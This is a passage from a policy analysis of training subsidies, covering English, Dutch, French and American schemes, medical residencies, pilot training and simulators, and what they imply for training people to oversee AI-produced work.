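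From 2002, the Employer Training Pilots offered employers in parts of England free or subsidised courses for staff whose qualifications fell below Level 2, roughly the standard of good passes in school exams at 16. Staff could take up to 35 or 70 hours of paid time off to study, depending on the area, and the government compensated employers for the wages. *The Impact of the Employer Training Pilots on the Take-up of Training* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2005) compared trends in eight pilot areas with those in two similar areas outside the scheme.

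In the first four areas, an estimated 8 per cent of eligible employers would have provided such training without the scheme, and the scheme raised this share by an estimated 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. About 4 per cent of eligible employers had joined by then, so only 10 to 15 per cent of those that joined were training because of the scheme. The other 85 to 90 per cent were deadweight, meaning they would have trained anyway. This deadweight estimate is rough, with a margin of error from 65 to 100 per cent.

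Twice as many employers would have trained staff anyway as joined the scheme, so all the participants could have been employers who would have trained without it. Abramovsky and colleagues suggest that training providers may have sold the scheme to their existing customers. In a separate survey, most participating employers agreed that they would have provided the training anyway. Neither more generous wage compensation nor more time off made a detectable difference.

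Ministers replied that employers may have spent the savings on other training, such as more advanced courses, which the evaluation would have missed. They extended the scheme to the whole country in 2006. The later results were no better. *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers* (Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues, 2011) reports no statistically significant effect on training in the first three years.

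### A Dutch tax deduction that delayed training

A subsidy can also change when firms train people without increasing how many they train. From 1998, Dutch firms could deduct from their taxable profits an extra 40 per cent of what they spent on training employees aged 40 or over. With profits taxed at 35 per cent, this deduction was worth 14 per cent of the cost. For a firm with a large training budget, a 10,000-guilder course cost 5,800 guilders after tax for a 39-year-old and 4,400 for a 41-year-old.

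Leuven and Oosterbeek (2000), in *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training*, found that 55 per cent of 41-year-olds had trained in the past year, compared with 38 per cent of 39-year-olds. To estimate how much workers would have trained without the deduction, they used a survey from 1994, before it existed, and the change since then among workers aged 25 to 30, whom it was unlikely to affect. The gap between the two ages overstates the deduction's success, because the 41-year-olds had trained about as much as expected without it, while the 39-year-olds had trained 23 percentage points less.

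In the published version, *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training*, Leuven and Oosterbeek (2004) attribute the gap mainly to firms postponing training for people who were about to turn 40. The samples of people close to 40 were small. The second survey also took place less than two years after the deduction began, so some of the delayed training may have happened after it. English employers instead brought training forward, rushing to enrol staff before funding for master's-level apprenticeships ended. Any subsidy for training overseers that depended on a trainee's age or start date would encourage employers to shift the timing of training in the same way, and comparing people just on either side of the cutoff would exaggerate the subsidy's effect.

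### Training grants in American states

The most favourable evidence comes from the United States, where almost every state gives some firms grants to train their own workers. *Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap?* (Dillon, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) studied firms that received these grants in 18 states. The median grant was $1,000 per trainee. Firms usually had to match the money, and most programmes also required them to raise trainees' wages and teach skills that their industry recognised.

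Grants were more common where many firms competed for the same workers, which is where firms have the most reason to fear losing people they train. After receiving a grant, firms grew faster for years than similar firms without one. A smaller share of their job ads were for professional jobs, and a larger share were for lower-skilled ones. Dillon and colleagues conclude that firms had been underinvesting in training and that the grants helped correct this.

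The location of the grants fits that conclusion, but the growth is weaker evidence. Firms choose whether to apply, and one that is about to expand has more reason to train its staff. Matching firms on past size and hiring removes some of this difference, but it cannot identify which managers planned to expand. A grant of $1,000 per trainee also seems small for such a lasting effect. The records do not include how much firms without grants trained, so they cannot be used to produce an estimate of deadweight like the English one.

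### France's apprenticeship bonus

France has tried a much larger subsidy. Under a 2018 law, it paid firms with fewer than 250 employees to take on apprentices studying for school-level qualifications, and spread the payments over three years to encourage long courses. During the pandemic, it replaced this with a bonus for almost any employer that took on an apprentice studying at any level up to a master's. According to Eurofound, the bonus was worth up to €5,000 for an apprentice under 18 and €8,000 for an adult, all paid in the first year.

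For a typical 20-year-old on an 18-month contract at the minimum apprentice wage, this covered 92 per cent of the pay, as Bruno Coquet calculates in a policy brief from the research centre OFCE (2024). The government also paid for the courses and exempted apprentices' wages from many taxes. The following figures come from that brief and a later one, OFCE (2026):

| Year | New apprenticeship contracts | Spending on hiring bonuses | All public spending on apprenticeships |
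|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 321,000 | €0.9 billion | €6.8 billion |
| 2023 | 849,000 | €3.9 billion | €23.1 billion |
| 2024 | 891,000 | €4.1 billion | €24.1 billion |
| 2025 | 847,000 | €3.4 billion | €22.2 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | 817,000 | €2.3 billion | €20.5 billion |

The bonus increased hiring. Economists at the French institute IPP compared firms just below and just above the 250-employee threshold, above which employers had to meet extra conditions. Firms just below the threshold hired more apprentices, and those just above it hired 18 per cent fewer. From such differences, the economists estimate that the bonus caused 80,500 hires in 2020, or 56 per cent of that year's increase.

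The figure is much lower as a share of all the hires that the bonus paid for. French firms in the study took on 479,000 apprentices in 2020, and more than 80 per cent of apprentices usually start in the second half of the year, when the bonus was available. If about 383,000 of these hires qualified, the bonus caused roughly one in five of them. The rest would have happened without it, though the older subsidy would have covered some of them.

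Coquet attributes 458,000 additional apprentice jobs by the end of 2023 to the bonus, alone or combined with the 2018 reform. He estimates that 252,000 of these jobs would not otherwise have existed, while the other 206,000 replaced ordinary jobs because apprentices were cheaper. IPP found no such replacement, but it looked only at 2020 and at people on temporary contracts or work placements. Hiring bonuses cost €3 billion more in 2023 than in 2019, or about €12,000 for each of the 252,000 jobs. This excludes course fees and tax exemptions, which cost far more.

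Most of the growth came from students in higher education, who rose from 45 per cent of apprentices at the end of 2019 to 63 per cent four years later. Fewer than 6 per cent of new apprentices in 2023 had been unemployed. The French government's inspectorates for social affairs and finance, Igas and IGF (2024), recommended ending the bonus at bachelor's and master's level. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, reports that 63 per cent of apprentices with the lowest vocational diploma had a job 18 months after leaving, compared with 36 per cent of students who took it at school. It reports that the difference at master's level appears limited. Employers choose their apprentices, so part of the gap at the lower level may be due to whom they chose.

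Subsidising master's students makes little sense as a policy against youth unemployment, but it might be more useful for training overseers. An engineering student who spends half the week at a firm can get practice that a classroom does not offer. France compétences (2026), the agency that funds the courses, reports that most apprentices who find work afterwards find it with another employer, so much of what they learn must be useful elsewhere. But firms received the bonus whatever work their apprentices did, and none of these evaluations tested whether the apprentices became better at judging work.

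### What happened when France cut the bonus

The bonus fell to €6,000 in 2023, and in 2025 to €5,000 for smaller employers and €2,000 for larger ones. According to L&E Global's *France* (2026), the amount has depended on the firm's size and the apprentice's course since March 2026. A large firm that takes on a master's student now gets €750, less than a tenth of what it could get in 2020.

New contracts fell by 4.9 per cent in 2025, their first fall since 2017. Contracts for higher-education courses fell by 7.7 per cent and those for school-level courses by 0.7 per cent. *Emploi* (2026), from the national statistics office Insee, reports that private firms lost 46,000 apprentices and other work-study employees in the second half of 2025. The finance committee of the Assemblée nationale heard that contracts would probably fall by a further 5 per cent in 2026.

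These declines are small for such large cuts, which suggests that many employers would have hired apprentices for much less than €8,000. The number of apprentices at master's level and above fell even less. Demongeot and Orzoni (2026), in *L'apprentissage au 31 décembre 2025*, count 0.6 per cent fewer than a year earlier, but slightly more apprentices in master's and engineering degrees. Some of these apprentices had signed contracts before the cuts, so the numbers may change.

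It is too early to conclude that firms would still make the remaining hires without public money. In 2025 an apprentice on average pay still cost the employer €705 a month after a €5,000 bonus, compared with €1,135 for an ordinary employee with the same gross pay. It is also hard to separate the effect of the subsidy cuts from that of the economic slowdown. Journal du Net's *L'Insee estime que l'emploi salarié privé a perdu près de 26 000 postes* (2026) reports that work-study contracts contributed heavily to the fall in private employment in the third quarter of 2026, when GDP also shrank.

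Rapid growth also made the scheme difficult to police. According to press reports cited in a written question in the Assemblée nationale, a national audit found that nearly 10 per cent of apprenticeship spending was at risk of fraud, abuse or irregularities. The number of training centres had quadrupled in seven years, to 4,000.

### Medical residency and the cap on funded places

The law requires doctors to practise under supervision, which gives medicine an advantage that none of these subsidies could create. American states generally require at least a year of residency, a period of paid hospital work after medical school, before they grant a full licence. Most residents stay three to seven years to qualify in a specialty. A national body accredits the programmes and sets minimum amounts of practice, such as 850 operations for a general surgeon. Hospitals can hire qualified doctors away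 from one another, but they cannot replace residency with a cheaper course.

The largest public funder is Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It makes two kinds of payment to teaching hospitals. The direct payment is

number of residents × cost per resident × Medicare's share of patient days

where the cost per resident is usually what the hospital spent in the mid-1980s, adjusted for inflation. The indirect payment recognises that teaching hospitals have higher costs, for example because they treat sicker patients. It raises Medicare's payment for each hospital stay by

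1.35 × [(1 + r)^0.405 − 1]

where r is the number of residents per bed.

Suppose a hospital has 100 residents and 400 beds, its cost per resident is $120,000, and Medicare patients account for 35 per cent of patient days. Medicare's direct payment covers that share of the residents' cost, or $4.2 million. At this ratio of residents to beds, the indirect payment adds 12.8 per cent to Medicare's other payments, or $10.2 million if those payments total $80 million. Together, the direct and indirect payments provide $144,000 per resident. In 2010 the commission that advises Congress on Medicare concluded that the indirect payment was more than twice the amount justified by teaching hospitals' extra costs.

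In 1997, when many experts expected a surplus of doctors, Congress limited the number of residents Medicare would fund at each existing hospital to roughly its 1996 level. Congress added 1,000 funded places in 2020 and another 200 in 2022. If our example hospital has reached its limit, Medicare pays it nothing extra for a 101st resident.

Hospitals nevertheless kept expanding their programmes. The number of residents grew by about 17 per cent between 1997 and 2012 and has grown further since. The Government Accountability Office found that about 70 per cent of teaching hospitals exceeded at least one of their limits on Medicare-funded residents in 2018. Those hospitals were willing to train extra doctors without extra Medicare money.

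### Do residents already pay for their training?

One possible explanation, from Becker's theory, is that residents pay for their training by accepting low wages. A first-year resident earns about $65,000 and may work up to 80 hours a week. A physician assistant, who has much less training and does some of the same work, earns about twice as much. In *The Economics of Graduate Medical Education* (2014), Amitabh Chandra, Dhruv Khullar and Gail Wilensky argued on these grounds that residents bear the cost of their own training and that Medicare's payments mainly benefit hospitals.

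But low pay could have another cause, the national system that matches residents with hospitals. Residents and hospitals rank each other, and salaries are set beforehand. In 2002 a group of residents sued, alleging that the system kept pay down by preventing hospitals from bidding for them. Congress blocked that claim in 2004 by exempting the system from antitrust law.

In *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match* (2015), the MIT economist Nikhil Agarwal estimated that family medicine residents earned $23,000 to $43,000 a year less than their work was worth to hospitals. The gap was larger at the programmes that doctors most wanted to join. He concluded that the likely cause was the limited number of places at good programmes, for which doctors would accept low pay even without the matching system. This is close to Becker's account, except that hospitals with desirable programmes can charge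 residents more, through lower pay, than the training costs.

Medicare unintentionally created another test in 1997, when it offered hospitals in New York about $400 million to train fewer residents. Many participating hospitals later withdrew, partly because replacing the residents' work was expensive. Teaching hospitals object that Medicare covers only part of what they spend on teaching, and they warn of a shortage of doctors. Even if both claims are true, an additional resident in a busy hospital could still bring in more than he or she costs.

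For hospitals above their limits, the subsidy therefore pays for few additional residents, although it may support other valuable services, such as emergency care. Funding tied to new places can add more residents. Since 2011, a separate federal programme has funded residencies in new or expanded programmes at community clinics, at about $160,000 a year for each resident. Many of these clinics could not have covered the cost from residents' work.

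Residents' work can cover the cost of their training because hospitals need it. If AI took over much of their note-taking and first readings of scans, an additional resident might cost a hospital more than they brought in. Hospitals that train more residents than their Medicare limits cover would then have a reason to cut places, and Medicare funding for additional residents would matter much more than it does now.

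### Airline pilots and the 1,500-hour rule

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for decades and must still be able to take over from it. American law requires them to have a lot of practice before they start. In 2009 a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, after the captain responded wrongly to a stall warning. Congress then required airline co-pilots to hold the same class of licence as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, up from as few as 250 for co-pilots before. Military pilots and graduates of some aviation courses can qualify with 750 to 1,250 hours.

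Trainee pilots usually pay the roughly $100,000 cost of flight school themselves. Many graduates then spend a year or two as instructors in small aircraft to build up their hours. Instructing is their junior work, but it has little in common with flying an airliner in a crew of two. Both pilots in the Buffalo crash had well over 1,500 hours. The Pilot Source Study, in which university researchers examined regional airlines' training records, did not find that pilots with more hours did better in training.

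In Europe, a cadet can become a co-pilot after about 240 hours of training designed for airline work, much of it in simulators. European airlines have a safety record comparable to that of American airlines, so the American 1,500-hour rule may require a lot of practice that adds little. Requiring young lawyers to spend 1,500 hours reviewing AI drafts could have the same problem, because a trainee could approve drafts without reading them closely.

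Airlines pay for training when they are short of pilots. In 2023, British Airways began a scheme that covers the cost of each cadet's training, about £100,000, and leads to a job with the airline. Airlines often use training repayment agreements when they pay for a pilot to qualify on a particular type of aircraft, a skill that any rival with the same type could use.

### What automation does to pilots' skills

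In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew pulled its nose up until it stalled, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators noted that the co-pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested how well such skills last. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their thoughts wander while the automation flew tended to do worse.

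These mental tasks resemble checking a contract more than handling the controls does. The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation, but it suggests that overseers' ability to notice errors may decline sooner than their ability to do routine work by hand.

American airline captains normally return to a simulator every six months to practice handling engine failures and other emergencies that they may never meet in service. Since 2019, American airlines have also had to use simulators to train pilots to recover from full stalls. Airlines pay for these sessions because a pilot who misses or fails them cannot fly passengers. Because the law applies to every airline, none can save money by leaving the practice to its rivals.

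### Residencies for office work

Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model*, an opinion article by Molly Kinder, proposes that law, consulting and similar professions create residencies like those in medicine. Young lawyers would shadow negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and gradually take charge of cases, while mentors discussed their choices with them. Firms that automated entry-level jobs would pay into a fund for these residencies. Kinder thinks taxpayers should not pay for them, but she suggests foundations could help design the courses and some residents could work in legal aid or public agencies.

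The comparison with medicine is weakest on funding. Medical residents treat patients from the start, and their work covers much of the cost of their training. Kinder wants legal residencies to aim for skill, "not billable hours", so the fund would have to replace the income lost to AI. Clients might pay for some of a resident's work on harder cases, but probably not for time spent watching a negotiation.

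Suppose a legal residency loses a firm $100,000 a year for three years, and the fund covers the full $300,000. Coquet thinks 45 per cent of French apprentice jobs replaced ordinary ones. If the same share of residencies would have existed anyway, the fund would spend about $545,000 for each additional overseer. At the 85 per cent deadweight of the English pilots, it would spend $2 million. These sums include transfers to firms that would have trained anyway, so the cost to society is lower, but the fund would still have to raise the full amount.

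Deadweight, the money spent on training that firms would have provided anyway, would be lower if hardly any firms were training, as in Colombia before its quota. A fund for AI-era residencies would therefore give better value in professions where junior places had almost disappeared than in those where firms were still hiring. It could start with small grants in a few professions and expand them only if places fell. But training takes years, so a fund that waited for junior places to collapse would leave a gap in the supply of overseers.

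Deciding which firms should pay is also difficult. A law firm that replaces 20 juniors with AI is easy to identify, but a new firm that uses AI from its first day has no jobs to cut. A charge only on firms that cut junior staff would favour the new firm and make others more cautious about hiring juniors they might not keep. A charge on all payrolls would avoid this but would be an ordinary training levy. The tax that Afrouzi and colleagues derive would cover the new firm because it falls on profits from automated tasks, but officials would have to work out which profits came from those tasks.

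Licensed professions could most easily define what a residency should teach, but even they often certify experience more loosely than medicine does. People who qualify as solicitors in England and Wales through the exam route introduced in 2021 need two years of work experience. A solicitor or a firm's compliance officer must confirm that the trainee completed it and had the opportunity to develop the required skills, but does not have to judge whether the trainee developed them. Consulting and software have no general licence, so their residencies would depend on each firm's own account of the training or on a new examination.

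A mandatory residency would also restrict entry. This can be justified in medicine because an untrained doctor could do harm and patients cannot easily judge a doctor's competence. The case is weaker for a consultant whose client is a large company. A residency requirement there might raise the pay of existing consultants while excluding people who could have learned in other ways.

### Simulators for catching AI's errors

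Catalini, Hui and Wu place more hope in simulated practice, in which people could encounter failures that seldom occur in ordinary work. Aviation supports part of this idea. An experienced airline pilot can learn to fly a new type of aircraft entirely in an approved simulator, and may carry passengers on the first real flight, with an instructor in the cockpit. A beginner still needs some time in real aircraft and then years beside a captain. Simulators have therefore worked best for extending and maintaining the skills of people who already have real experience.

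Flight simulators also work partly because engineers know how an aircraft behaves and regulators can check a simulator against it. Nobody can model a client, an opposing lawyer and a court as precisely. Practice at finding errors in documents requires less modelling, because trainees can work on the same kind of document a real reviewer would see.

Doctors who read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service already take a similar test. The test, called PERFORMS, gives them difficult cases with known answers and shows how their results compare with their colleagues'. They take it regularly, and also read thousands of real mammograms each year. Testing trainee lawyers on AI drafts with known errors, as a levy fund might, would likewise certify a skill more directly than counting hours. It would not teach them how to handle a client, and trainees will probably read a draft more carefully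 when they know it is part of a test than they would read a real one at the end of a long day.

Firms may buy such exercises anyway if they are cheap, so much of a general subsidy for simulators could go to purchases they would have made without it. Firms have much less reason to share the AI errors that good exercises depend on. A law firm that published its AI's mistakes would embarrass itself and help its rivals, although every firm could learn from them. Public money could pay for a shared collection of errors, with clients' details removed, and for experts to keep adding errors from newer AI systems.

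Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, and has published them without names. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A similar system for AI errors would need similar protection, because a firm that reported a flawed contract might otherwise give its client evidence for a lawsuit. The system would also miss errors that nobody had caught, which are the ones overseers most need to learn to recognize.
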